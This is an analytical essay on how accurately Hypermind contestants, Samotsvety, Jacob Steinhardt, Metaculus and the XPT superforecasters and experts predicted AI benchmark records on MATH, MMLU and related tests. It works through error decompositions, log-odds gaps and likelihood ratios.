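Samotsvety, a team that Steinhardt hired separately, forecast MATH for 2026. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of the team's distribution, so the team gave roughly a one-in-four chance to a higher score in 2026. Its median was therefore below 50.3%, whereas the Hypermind contestants' median was 52% for June 2025. The team was thus more cautious about MATH than a contest that anyone could enter. Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so his forecast and the team's may share the same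 reasoning.

In rough order, the contestants were closest to the 2021 MATH result, with Lifland, Steinhardt and Samotsvety behind them. The differences seem to reflect a consistent tendency to forecast high or low. Steinhardt expected less progress than the contestants on both of the benchmarks he commented on, and Lifland expected less on all four. Lifland had thought Steinhardt too willing to defer to a crowd of unknown quality, but moving towards that crowd would have improved Lifland's own forecasts on three of the four benchmarks.

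### Were the conditions to blame?

In a workshop talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) discussed what one should and shouldn't conclude from such a large miss. One possibility is that the contest was badly designed and the contestants could have done better under other conditions.

Hypermind's cap on the width of forecasts varied from question to question for no obvious reason. Lifland complained about the cap before any results were known, saying that without it he would have made all his forecasts substantially wider. In his notes on MMLU, he asked why the maximum was so low. He estimated about a 40% chance that, without the cap, the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval, and perhaps inside the crowd's.

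He had not reached the cap on MATH. He would probably have given more weight to high scores if the site had let him combine several curves, as Metaculus does. But he was about 90% sure that a score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

A single symmetric curve is poorly suited to forecasting a test on which scores start near zero. A bell curve centred on 12.7% with a 5% chance of exceeding 50.3% would have a standard deviation of about 23 points, which would put 29% of the probability on scores below zero. Forecasters needed a lopsided distribution, with most of the probability at low scores and a long tail extending to high ones.

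But forecasters don't always make their distributions wide enough, even when they can. On Metaculus, outcomes fell in the extreme 5% of Lifland's distributions too often, and he concluded that his tails there were also too short on average. A cap on width also can't explain why the contestants' central forecast for MATH was 38 points too low.

Hypermind's display may have affected the centre of the forecasts. A participant in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT, commenting under *AI forecasting two years in*, recalled that Hypermind plotted each benchmark's current score next to the forecast. He suspected that this had anchored ignorant forecasters downwards, and he thought Hypermind's contestants were less well informed than other forecasters. Anchoring would pull every forecast towards the current score, which would improve accuracy on a benchmark that barely moved. It may have contributed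 to the misses on the language benchmarks, but it didn't stop contestants from forecasting too much progress on adversarial CIFAR-10.

The pay was low. Between 60 and 70 people shared each benchmark's $5,000, an average of about $80 each, or $20 per target date. For 2022, the first year, the average contestant stood to earn only about $8 for forecasting MATH, if Hypermind divided that year's $3,000 equally among the six questions. Steinhardt later said the contestants seemed not to be especially good at questions about AI, or else hadn't tried hard enough.

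Samotsvety's forecast is the best answer to these complaints. The group was paid far more and used a tool that allowed any shape of distribution, but it still underestimated MATH. Better pay and software may still make a difference, since Samotsvety forecast only one benchmark and for a different date. But the poor conditions at Hypermind can't be the main reason forecasters underestimated MATH.

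### What a forecaster could have known

The misses are harder to excuse because evidence available in 2021 pointed to faster progress on language benchmarks. Lifland decided afterwards that he had paid too little attention to how quickly systems tend to improve on new ones. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, systems overtook the human score in about a year and a half. Owain Evans, a researcher, cited LAMBADA, where a system predicts the last word of a passage. The record rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH.

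Evans also pointed out that few systems had been tried on MATH by 2021. The published results came from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, without the later techniques of having a model write out its reasoning step by step and taking the most common of many answers. Hendrycks and colleagues had extrapolated from those results to an impossibly large model, but results from systems without these techniques couldn't show how much the techniques would add. Minerva used both, and Google had also trained it on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Lifland likewise thought he had underestimated the easy improvements that would follow after GPT-3 drew so many people to language models.

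These reasons are valuable because they distinguish between benchmarks. They would have raised the forecasts for MATH and MMLU without changing the one for adversarial CIFAR-10. But they came after the results. Evans said he was reasoning in hindsight when he suggested that even a score of 80% had deserved more than a 5% chance. LAMBADA is also a hand-picked example, and neither he nor Lifland knew of a thorough comparison across many benchmarks. A forecaster who had collected the data in 2021 would have had a good argument for a wide distribution on MATH, though probably not for a median near 50%.

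### The targets for 2023, 2024 and 2025

Steinhardt published evaluations of the 2022 and 2023 results, but nobody seems to have scored the 2024 and 2025 targets. A parallel Metaculus question with 60 forecasters, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), was also delayed. It closed on 29 June 2025 and was due to be resolved two months later, but the site still listed it as awaiting resolution in October 2025.

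Even without an official score, the 2021 median forecasts for MATH can be compared with the known records. The 2024 row uses an earlier record as a lower bound, because a record can't fall.

| Target date | Median forecast in 2021 | Record | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 | 1.94 |
| 30 June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 48.6 | 2.15 |
| 30 June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% | at least 38.6 | at least 1.63 |
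| 30 June 2025 | 52% | 97.3% | 45.3 | 3.50 |

The 2025 figure is DeepSeek's result on 500 of the problems, so the score on the full test could differ a little. The contestants' interval for that date ran from about 40% to 60%. Steinhardt warned when he first reported it that the website might have made it artificially narrow, but no reasonable widening would have reached 97%.

In log-odds, the forecast missed by much more for 2025 than for either of the first two dates. The 2025 error is slightly smaller than the 2023 error in percentage points only because scores cannot exceed 100%. The contestants had expected progress to speed up, from about 8 points in the second year to 21 in the fourth. Steinhardt noted that the same trend would lead to about 80% by 2028, which seemed wild to him. Minerva came within two points of the contestants' 2025 median on the first of their four target dates,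 and OpenAI's o1 passed 90% before the end of 2024.

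## Forecasts made in mid-2022 for June 2023

In July 2022, soon after publishing the first year's forecast errors, Steinhardt forecast the MATH and MMLU records for June 2023. His medians were 73% for MATH and 82% for MMLU, and the records were 69.6% and 86.4%. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. The Hypermind contestants, who had made new forecasts for the same date, did worse. Nearly all of the difference between the three came from how much progress they expected overall, although Steinhardt also had one argument about MMLU that didn't follow from general optimism about AI.

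### How Steinhardt built his forecasts

Steinhardt's research group listed considerations, looked up the relevant numbers, made initial forecasts, discussed them and then revised them.

In its most detailed approach to MATH, the group listed ways to improve on Minerva, which chose its answers by majority vote among many attempts. For a smaller version of the model, at least 68% of the problems had a correct solution among 256 attempts, 25 points more than the majority vote got right. A better way of choosing among the attempts could therefore add a lot, and the group could easily imagine a gain of 8 points. It also considered more training on mathematical text (about 5 points), better prompts for step-by-step reasoning (3 to 5), a model trained on enough data for its size (4) and a larger model (a couple of points). Some of these improvements would probably not happen within a year. Steinhardt's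 median forecast was a gain of 21 points, to 71%, if a large organisation tried to raise the score.

He also calculated that the record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021 and would reach 85.1% by June 2023 at that pace. But progress on a benchmark often slows after a big early jump, so he guessed that it would continue at 60% of the earlier pace, which again gave 71%. The agreement between the two methods is less impressive than it looks, because a guess of 40% would have given 64% and one of 80% would have given 78%.

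Steinhardt also estimated a 12% chance of no progress on MATH. Six language models had set broad records since the start of 2019, about 1.7 a year, and if such models arrive at random, the chance of a year without one is 18%. He put the chance of a year without a major project on mathematics at about 33%. Multiplying these gives 6%, which he raised to 12%, partly because the two events are probably related and partly because a new language model might not be tested on MATH.

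His first median for MATH was 71%, and he raised it to 73% after seeing that Metaculus was at 74%. Deferring to the crowd made his forecast slightly worse, since by interpolation the actual record was at about the 47th percentile of his first forecast and the 41st percentile of the one he published.

On MMLU, Chinchilla held the record with 67.5%. But Minerva was much better at the 19 science and mathematics subjects among the test's 57, scoring 75.0% on them to Chinchilla's 54.9%. A model with Minerva's results in those subjects and Chinchilla's in the rest would have scored:

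67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2

No such model existed, and Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that someone would build one within the year. He still used 74.2% as his starting point. Adding 5 points for other improvements gave 79%, while continuing the past trend at three-quarters of its pace gave 85%. After allowing for the chance that no new record-setting language model would appear, he chose a median of 82%, with a 25% chance of a result below 77% and a 25% chance of one above 89%.

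### Comparing the medians

| | Record in mid-2022 | Steinhardt | Metaculus | Hypermind | Record in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50.3% | 73% | 74% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 67.5% | 82% | about 83% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

The forecasts are medians from mid-July 2022. The Metaculus figure for MMLU comes from a reader's comment under Steinhardt's July post. In the post itself, Steinhardt wrote only that the crowd's forecast was very similar to his own.

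Steinhardt's median forecasts were 3.4 points too high on MATH and 4.4 too low on MMLU, while Metaculus's were 4.4 too high and 3.4 too low. Both therefore have a mean squared error of 15.5. Metaculus expected about one more point of progress than Steinhardt on each test, which made it less accurate on MATH and more accurate on MMLU. Despite the tie on medians, *AI forecasting two years in* gives Metaculus a slight edge because Steinhardt's error on MMLU was the larger of his two.

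Hypermind's forecasts were too low on both tests, by 5.5 points on MATH and 13.9 on MMLU. Its mean squared error was 111.7, of which 94.1 came from its average error and 17.6 from the variance of its errors. The variance was 15.2 for both Steinhardt and Metaculus, so Hypermind was almost as good at judging the difference between the tests, though much less accurate overall. Adding 9.7 points, the average size of its misses, to both of Hypermind's medians would have given 73.8% and 82.2%, within a point of Steinhardt's forecasts. The average error accounts for about 97% of the gap in mean squared error between Hypermind and Steinhardt when errors are measured in percentage points, and about 89% in log-odds, so the choice of scale doesn't matter much.

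All three also expected MATH to gain 8 or 9 points more than MMLU, but the two rose by nearly the same amount, 19.3 points on MATH and 18.9 on MMLU. Steinhardt had reasoned that MATH had more easy improvements left, while MMLU was past its stage of huge initial gains. The crowds may have thought the same.

The Metaculus crowd overestimated MATH performance for June 2023 but underestimated it for June 2025. Its July 2022 median for June 2025 was 88%, about nine points below the 97.3% that DeepSeek had reported by then.

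Steinhardt judged that Hypermind had done better on MATH than either he or Metaculus had, despite its lower median. Hypermind's contestants had given a narrower distribution, and the result fell inside it. If, for example, their forecast was a bell curve centred on 64.1% with a standard deviation of 5 points, it would have put about 4.4% of its probability on each percentage point near the actual record. Steinhardt's much wider distribution put about 2.4% on each, even though its median was closer to the record.

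An equally narrow forecast would have scored very badly on MMLU. A curve of that width centred on 72.5% puts less than 0.2% of its probability on each percentage point near 86.4%, compared with about 3.6% for Steinhardt. In log scores, the narrow forecaster gains 0.6 on MATH and loses 3.1 on MMLU. Hypermind therefore comes first on MATH and last on MMLU, and the total depends almost entirely on MMLU.

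### Hypermind's forecast of 72.5% on MMLU

Steinhardt's remark about Hypermind's MMLU forecast is the best evidence that he knew something the contestants had missed. In his July post he said that their median of 72.5% seemed too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. If there was a 65% chance that someone would do this, the median should have been at least 74.2%.

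This argument is specific to MMLU. Someone who merely expected AI to improve quickly would have had no reason to compare Chinchilla's and Minerva's results subject by subject. Steinhardt also noted that Hypermind's median for MATH was much lower than his, but he didn't call it a mistake. The MATH forecast turned out tolerably well, while the MMLU forecast he criticised turned out badly.

The record passed 74.2% within about three months, when Google's Flan-PaLM scored 75.2%. Google achieved this score by training an existing model on a large collection of tasks written as instructions, so the prediction came true through a somewhat different method.

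However, raising Hypermind's median to 74.2% would have corrected only 1.7 points of a 13.9-point miss. GPT-4 produced most of the remaining rise, and the calculation did not account for how good GPT-4 would be. The 65% was also an intuition, so a contestant who thought the chance was 45% could consistently have forecast 72.5%.

Hypermind's contestants had four more weeks after the July post to revise their forecasts, yet the result was still far outside their final distribution. Anyone could look up the published scores of both models. The comparison is therefore at least as much evidence that the contestants neglected public information as that Steinhardt had foresight. It is also a single case, and he had two forecasts to criticise, so he could have picked the worse one by luck.

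### What Steinhardt got right about the causes

Steinhardt had written down his reasons, so he could check them as well as the numbers. The new MATH record came from a paper by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, who fine-tuned GPT-4 (trained it further) on mathematical material. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt estimates how much each source contributed.

| Source of improvement on MATH | Forecast in 2022 (points) | Steinhardt's estimate in 2023 (points) |
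|---|---|---|
| Choosing better among many attempts | 8, possibly up to 25 | Not counted under the rules |
| More mathematical training data | About 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A model better trained for its size | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| A larger model | A couple, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | Not on the list | 2 |

The estimates add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual rise of 19.3. They are guesses, because OpenAI published few details about GPT-4's size and training data.

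The largest item, 8 points for step-by-step reasoning, was only partly a success. Lightman and colleagues had the model write solutions to practice problems, kept those with the right answer, and trained the model on them. They did this to give the solutions a uniform format, but Steinhardt suspects it also made the model more accurate, because a similar method had raised scores on GSM8K, an easier mathematics test, from 74% to 82%. But in 2022 he had mainly been thinking of a different technique, finding better ways to prompt a finished model.

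He also acknowledges that he forgot larger models usually train on more data, and that he didn't consider that a new record-holder might be worse than the old one in some respects. For example, the OpenAI team used 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical material, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

Lightman and colleagues found a better way to choose among many attempts, which added about 10 points, but they used training data that the question's rules did not allow. If the rules had allowed that data, the record would have been about 80%, and the MATH forecasts from Steinhardt, Metaculus and Hypermind would all have been too low.

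Steinhardt had expected gains on MMLU to come from general improvements in language models rather than work on the test itself. He was right, since GPT-4 set the record after seeing five sample questions, without special training. He also named larger models as an important source, though he probably underestimated how much they would help. He had expected better step-by-step prompting to contribute too, but the record didn't use it. He calls this a near miss because such techniques existed and researchers had used them on other benchmarks. That is a bit generous, because predicting a record includes predicting which methods people will try.

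These checks are better evidence of understanding than the two medians. If the MATH record had come from a model with a calculator, which the group had also considered, Steinhardt's forecast could have been just as accurate even though his main reasons were wrong. He correctly expected MMLU scores to rise through general progress, and the advance on MATH did come from more targeted work. Yet this did not help him predict the relative gains on the two tests better than the other forecasters, because he forecast almost the same gap between them. There is no comparable list of reasons from Metaculus or Hypermind, so it is hard to say whether he understood the causes better than they did.

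### How far two questions can support a ranking

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and then Hypermind. Only Metaculus, Hypermind and Steinhardt had forecast the record scores for June 2023. The XPT's questions covered 2024 and 2030, so he compared its 2024 forecasts with Metaculus's August 2023 medians for 2024, which were 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU.

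He trusted those medians because Metaculus users had seen a further year of progress and had done well on the 2023 questions. But this makes Metaculus both a competitor and the standard for judging other competitors, and it was trusted as the standard partly because it had done well on the same two questions. The medians did at least point in the right direction for MATH. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, had asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score by the start of 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%.

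Hypermind's ranking below the XPT superforecasters is particularly uncertain because it is based on forecasts for different years. Steinhardt also counted the contestants' large misses in the first year against them. Those misses are fair evidence about overconfidence, but they were on questions the XPT groups had not answered.

Even among the three with forecasts for June 2023, small changes in the results would have altered the order. Hypermind's median would have been the closest on MATH if the record had been 1.1 points lower, and on MMLU if the record had been below about 77%. The MMLU record was still 75.2% in October 2022.

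Both final records also came from GPT-4, so the two questions are closer to one test of judgement than to two independent ones. Steinhardt thinks that even in hindsight it wasn't obvious that GPT-4 would come out in time and that someone would fine-tune it on mathematics. If nobody had fine-tuned it, the MATH record might have stayed close to 50%, which would have favoured Hypermind again.

Metaculus also publishes scores for its crowd, averaged over the whole time a question was open. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a flat distribution gets a baseline score of 0, and the average on questions with a numerical answer is about 13. The crowd scored 7.1 on Metaculus' MATH question for June 2023, where the final quartiles were 70.7% and 79.5% and the result was below both. It scored 49.4 on the MMLU question, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*.

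The MMLU score partly reflects hindsight. The middle half of the crowd's final distribution ran only from 85.6% to 87.9%, which suggests that it dates from after OpenAI published GPT-4's result in March 2023. The July 2022 forecasts are a fairer test. According to the FAQ, scores on individual questions are "not very informative".

Two good forecasts are weak grounds for expecting Metaculus to lead on AI, and its record on an earlier, larger set of questions is less encouraging. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. The site's average log score on those 69 was 0.70, better than chance but far below its average of 2.17 on all questions with a numerical answer, according to Open Philanthropy. However, the AI questions may have been harder, and the study used a different aggregate from the one Steinhardt used.

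Ajeya and Piper (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, the Planned Obsolescence post cited above, suggest instead that machine-learning researchers were getting better at forecasting. Steinhardt's forecasts were certainly much better than his informal expectations in 2021. But MATH was also easier to forecast the second time, since a forecast of no progress would have missed by 43 points in 2022 and by only 19 in 2023. Steinhardt is also just one researcher, who spent an hour on the problem with his group, so his improvement is not much evidence about the rest of the profession. Ajeya and Piper themselves describe a mid-2022 survey in which AI experts expected systems to need years to write a high-school history essay, which ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do within months.

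### Different dates, shared information and inside knowledge

Forecasters on Metaculus and Hypermind were predicting the same thing, because Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* copied Hypermind's rules, which excluded models trained specifically on MMLU data.

Hypermind's contest closed later, however, so its contestants could read Steinhardt's numbers and reasoning before they finished. This should have helped them, which makes their poor result on MMLU look worse. If they had done well, it would have been hard to tell whether they had judged the question well themselves or copied him.

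Some XPT participants read his blog too. One cited the first-year results and took them as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". That lesson is reasonable, but applying it raises every forecast and doesn't help forecasters predict which test will improve fastest.

Some of Hypermind's forecasts may also have been out of date. In a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*, the participant who suspected that Hypermind's display had anchored forecasters also asked whether the results included 2021 entries that contestants had never revised. If so, part of the error on MMLU came from contestants not updating their entries, rather than from what they believed in August 2022. Old entries can't have dominated the MATH forecast, since its median had risen from 21% to 64.1% after Minerva. They could still have lowered the MMLU forecast, where a moderately low number would have looked less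 implausible.

The same participant had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Another reader objected that prediction markets should encourage people to trade on inside information because it makes the forecasts more accurate. A third replied that OpenAI's employees and early testers had promised to keep such information secret, and that using it would wrong the company even if it improved the forecasts.

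Inside information can distort a comparison of forecasters whether or not the people who have it take part. The participant who withdrew kept a well-informed high forecast out of the averages, though one person would probably have changed them very little. If others knew the result and forecast anyway, their group's accuracy would partly reflect access to OpenAI rather than skill. This matters less for forecasts from July 2022 than for the XPT's final round in October or for Metaculus scores that cover the following months, when more people could have seen what GPT-4 could do.

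## The XPT forecasts of MATH, MMLU and QuALITY

Superforecasters and domain experts in the XPT answered the same benchmark questions, for the same dates and over the same months. This makes them easier to compare than Hypermind's contestants, Metaculus users and Steinhardt, who differed in when they forecast and what they had read. The experts assigned two to four times as much probability to the actual results as the superforecasters did. But nearly all of that advantage seems to come from expecting faster progress by about the same amount on every question, so it is poor evidence that the experts could tell which benchmarks would see the fastest progress.

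### How participants made their forecasts

The solo forecasts, separate teams and mixed teams described earlier were part of a four-stage process that ended on 31 October 2022. On questions about quantities, such as the best score on MATH, each participant gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of their distribution. Each team also summarised its members' arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good summaries.

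Many of the tournament's questions ran to 2050 or 2100, too far ahead for the organisers to pay people for accuracy. According to an account of the AI-risk forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, they used reciprocal scoring for years after 2030, which rewards participants for correctly predicting other superforecasters' and experts' answers. The benchmark questions asked about 2024 and 2030, so the organisers could reward accuracy directly.

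XPT participants had a heavy workload. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to cover more. Another participant, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 announcement, remembered spending about 90 minutes on one first-stage forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates. With this workload, participants may have spent only a few minutes on MATH or QuALITY, and either group might have done better with more time.

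Accounts differ on the earlier of the two target dates. Steinhardt gives it as 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 announcement also describes 2024 as the tournament's short-run horizon. But in September 2025 the institute wrote on X that participants had predicted the best scores "by June 2025". The later date may be a mistake, because the institute's accuracy report covers questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and a question about 2024 could easily have resolved by then.

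The choice of date makes little difference to how far the forecasts missed. The MATH record was 94.8% at the start of 2025 and 97.3% by June, and MMLU scores had passed 90% before the end of 2024. But the date does determine whether the MATH result fell inside the experts' range, whose upper end was 95%.

### A nearly uniform gap

The first two columns of figures below show the probabilities each group gave to what happened, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports them. The last row is for an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, counted here as having happened. The other columns show the gap between the groups in log-odds, and what the superforecasters' probabilities would have been with each raised by the average gap.

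| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Gap in log-odds | Superforecasters, shifted by 1.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.98 | 26% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.46 | 21% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.12 | 46% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.39 | 7.5% |

For MATH, the superforecasters' 9.3% is ln(0.093/0.907) = −2.28 in log odds and the experts' 21.4% is −1.30, a gap of 0.98. The average of the four gaps is 1.23. Adding 1.23 to each superforecaster figure and converting back to a probability gives numbers within five percentage points of the experts' on every question. Someone who knew nothing about the tests could therefore have reproduced the experts' forecasts fairly closely by raising all the superforecasters' forecasts by this amount.

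The mean squared value of these gaps is 1.56. We can split it the same way as a forecaster's errors: 1.52 comes from the average gap and 0.04 from differences between the questions, so the uniform shift accounts for about 98% of it.

Percentage points are a bad scale for comparing these gaps because some of the probabilities are close to zero. On that scale the gaps look much less even, running from 6.3 points on the Olympiad to 23.4 on QuALITY. The result doesn't depend on using log-odds, though. Treating each group's forecast as a bell curve puts the experts' curve between 0.53 and 0.79 standard deviations further towards fast progress on all four questions.

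If one group had known more about a particular test, the gap between the two groups' probabilities would be much larger on that test than on the others. The largest gap is on MMLU, which is also part of the only difference in how the groups ranked the results. Both groups gave the QuALITY result the highest probability and the Olympiad result the lowest, but the experts thought the MMLU result was more likely than the MATH result, and the superforecasters thought it was less likely.

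This is weak evidence. If the superforecasters had said 11% on MMLU instead of 7.2%, the gap would have been the same as on MATH. The experts' figures for the two tests are only 3.6 points apart. About 30 AI experts answered the tournament's main AI-risk questions. If a similar number forecast the benchmarks, and their individual probabilities had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average would have a standard error of about 3.7 points. The errors on the two tests would partly cancel because many of the same people answered both, but the order could still be due to who happened to take part.

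The experts may still have been able to discriminate between events that would happen and events that wouldn't. All four events happened, so a group with real insight would have looked much like one that was merely more optimistic about AI. The experts might have known why AI was about to succeed on each test, and those reasons might have raised each forecast by about the same amount. Uniform optimism is a simpler explanation, but it would produce the same figures.

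The groups' probabilities indirectly suggest that neither was good at comparing the questions. If a group had judged the differences between the tests correctly and been equally too cautious on all of them, it would have given every outcome roughly the same probability, provided its distributions were equally wide. Instead, the superforecasters' probabilities ranged from 2.3% to 20.1%, and the experts' from 8.6% to 43.5%. In log-odds, the standard deviation across the four questions was 0.85 for the superforecasters and 0.75 for the experts. The experts' probabilities therefore varied slightly less, but both groups were much more surprised by the Olympiad than by QuALITY.

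The experts also underestimated the results. Forecasts centred on the results would have given about a 50% chance to scores at least as high as the actual ones, which is 0 in log-odds. The superforecasters averaged −2.49 and the experts −1.26, so the experts were about half as far from 0.

### How strongly the results favour the experts

The ratio of the two groups' probabilities for an event measures how strongly the event supports one group's forecasts over the other's. For MATH, the ratio is 0.214/0.093, or 2.3 to 1 in the experts' favour. The ratios for MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad are 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7.

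If the four events are independent, the ratios can be multiplied together:

2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

If the four events were independent, their joint probability would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. Someone who initially thought either group equally likely to have the right probabilities would then end up about 98% confident in the experts. But both groups would also have done terribly. It is much more plausible that the events were connected, and that both groups were wrong about one or two things that affected them all.

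The four results were obviously connected. A single model, OpenAI's o1, passed 90% on both MATH and MMLU, and better language models also read long passages and solve Olympiad problems more reliably. At the other extreme, if the four results amount to one piece of evidence about the pace of AI, the best summary is the typical ratio, the fourth root of 65, which is only 2.8 to 1. The same person would then be about 74% confident in the experts.

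The true ratio must be between 2.8 and 65, and is probably closer to 2.8. Four questions with a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and raising 2.8 to that power gives roughly 3.4 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the ratio would be a little over 5 to 1. This is only a rough way to scale the evidence, and nobody knows the right correlation, but only a very low one would give a ratio near 65.

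Even if the ratio were 65 to 1, the experts' whole advantage could have come from one correct belief, that AI would advance faster than the superforecasters thought. After the uniform shift of 1.23, the superforecasters' probabilities for the four events are almost as good as the experts', and the ratio is less than 1.1 to 1, still assuming independence.

### Did the experts simply hear about Minerva first?

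Google announced Minerva's record on MATH just as participants were making their first forecasts, and the median first-stage forecast was made in July. A participant who had not heard of Minerva would have based their forecast on a record of about 7% instead of 50.3%.

Many superforecasters seem to have been in this position. Their first-stage 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above the score Minerva had already reached. The experts' first forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt took this as evidence that the superforecasters' intuitions were miscalibrated. He acknowledged, however, that some may have run out of time and that the experts may simply have known about Minerva sooner.

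The Hypermind and Samotsvety forecasts show that an upper limit of 55% was not unusual among forecasts made before the announcement. The first-stage figure therefore shows that the superforecasters shared the general underestimate of MATH. It is weaker evidence that they were worse than the experts, who might have made similar forecasts if Google had made its announcement a month later.

In response to one published result, the superforecasters eventually raised their 95th percentile for MATH by more than 30 points, to somewhere between 89% and 95% by the final stage. (Steinhardt does not state the figure in his text, but his comparison with Metaculus implies this range.) By contrast, four months of argument barely changed either group's forecasts of extinction risk.

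The institute's 9.3% must mostly reflect these later forecasts, since a group whose 95th percentile was 55% would hardly have given that much probability to a score in the nineties. By October, when the median final forecast was made, Minerva had been public for about three months, so knowledge of it was no longer limited to the experts, though some superforecasters may not have adjusted fully.

The pattern of the gaps also counts against Minerva as the main explanation. Minerva set its record on MATH, so knowing about it earlier should have helped the experts most there, but MATH has the smallest gap of the four. The gap on MATH may be small because everybody had heard of such a dramatic result by October, while experts still knew more about quieter advances in language models. That is plausible, but it attributes the experts' advantage to general familiarity with the field, which would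 raise all their forecasts together, instead of to knowledge of Minerva.

Early knowledge of GPT-4's score could have affected the MMLU forecasts. At least one participant knew the score and did not forecast on that question. If others knew it and forecast anyway, and more of them were experts, the gap would be larger on MMLU than on the other tests, which it is. But there is no evidence that this happened, and the MMLU gap is only slightly above average, so there isn't much to explain.

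### Steinhardt's check on the upper tails

In August 2023, the 2024 results were still unknown, so Steinhardt used the Metaculus crowd's forecast at the time to estimate how likely the record was to exceed each group's 95th percentile.

| Metaculus's chance of a record above the group's 95th percentile | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 25% | 15% |
| MMLU | 50% | 30% |

If a group had set its 95th percentile correctly, the chance of the record exceeding it would have been about 5%. By this test, both groups set their 95th percentiles too low, the superforecasters more so. On MMLU, Metaculus forecasters gave about even odds that the record would beat a score that superforecasters had considered very unlikely.

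The later results support this. For MATH, the experts' median forecast was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. The record at the start of 2025, 94.8%, was just below that 95th percentile, and the 97.3% reached in June 2025 was above it. Metaculus's figures imply that the superforecasters' 95th percentile was below 94.8%, so both results exceeded it. On MMLU, the superforecasters' 95th percentile was close to Metaculus's median of 90.2%, and the record had passed 90% by the end of 2024.

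The check also shows that the typical expert did better than the superforecasters by expecting higher scores, not by being less certain. The experts' distributions were narrower than the superforecasters' between the median and the 95th percentile.

Steinhardt's forecast for MATH in 2024 shows how much the experts' narrow intervals hurt their accuracy. His median was 80.7%, almost the same as theirs, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, and Metaculus gave only a 7% chance to a higher record. He attributed the difference to practice, because most inexperienced forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be. In bell curves fitted to these numbers, the probability of a record of 94.8% or more is about 8.4% for Steinhardt and 5.2% for the experts. That is a difference of 0.5 in log-odds, half the gap between superforecasters and experts on MATH.

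### Where does 21.4% come from?

If the typical expert put the 95th percentile for MATH at 95%, they gave only about a 5% chance to a record of 94.8% or higher. Yet the institute puts the experts' probability at 21.4%, and its summary does not explain how it calculated that figure.

The institute may have averaged the individual probabilities. A few high probabilities can raise an average a lot without affecting the median. If eight out of ten experts gave the result a 5% chance and the other two gave it 87%, the average would be 21.4% and the median 5%. The institute generally reports medians for the XPT, but an average would explain why the probability is so much higher than the median percentiles suggest.

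The institute may also have resolved the question with a lower score. The bell curve that fits the experts' median and 95th percentile gives a 21.4% chance of a record of about 87% or higher. The record could have been that low if the rules excluded some systems or the leaderboard didn't yet include the latest models. Or the institute may have counted the probability of a range of scores around the result, instead of all scores above it.

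If the figures are averages, disagreement among the experts would have raised their probability for an extreme result, even though each expert's own distribution was narrow. A group with a few enthusiasts and many sceptics would then score better on a surprising outcome than a group whose members all held the average view, so part of the gap of 1.23 would reflect the experts' disagreement. A lower official score would not have this effect, since both groups would have forecast the same result.

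The gap is uniform either way, because the institute presumably used the same method for both groups. But a randomly chosen expert probably would not have said 21.4%. The typical expert may have considered the MATH result almost as unlikely as the typical superforecaster did.

### Who counted as an expert

The account written with Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while the institute's 2025 posts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The first pair of figures cannot be right, because the account's own table lists 88 superforecasters who forecast the risk from AI. The same table lists 30 AI experts who forecast the risk of a catastrophe and 29 who forecast the risk of extinction.

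Two analysts sorted the applicants into categories by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements after a group discussion. The AI experts therefore had a relevant record in AI or its risks, but had not necessarily built language models. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants and could easily have missed some. He also thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. If he was broadly right, the experts' forecasts were probably better because they followed AI more closely or took it more seriously, not because they had technical knowledge of the benchmarks.

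McCluskey also complicates the comparison, because he was a superforecaster who worried about AI and read about it constantly. He recalled that many of his fellow superforecasters thought recent progress was the same sort of hype that had disappointed people before. He understood their view, since anyone who had followed AI through news headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggerated claims, and he admitted that in 2022 he found it hard to put into words why this time was different.

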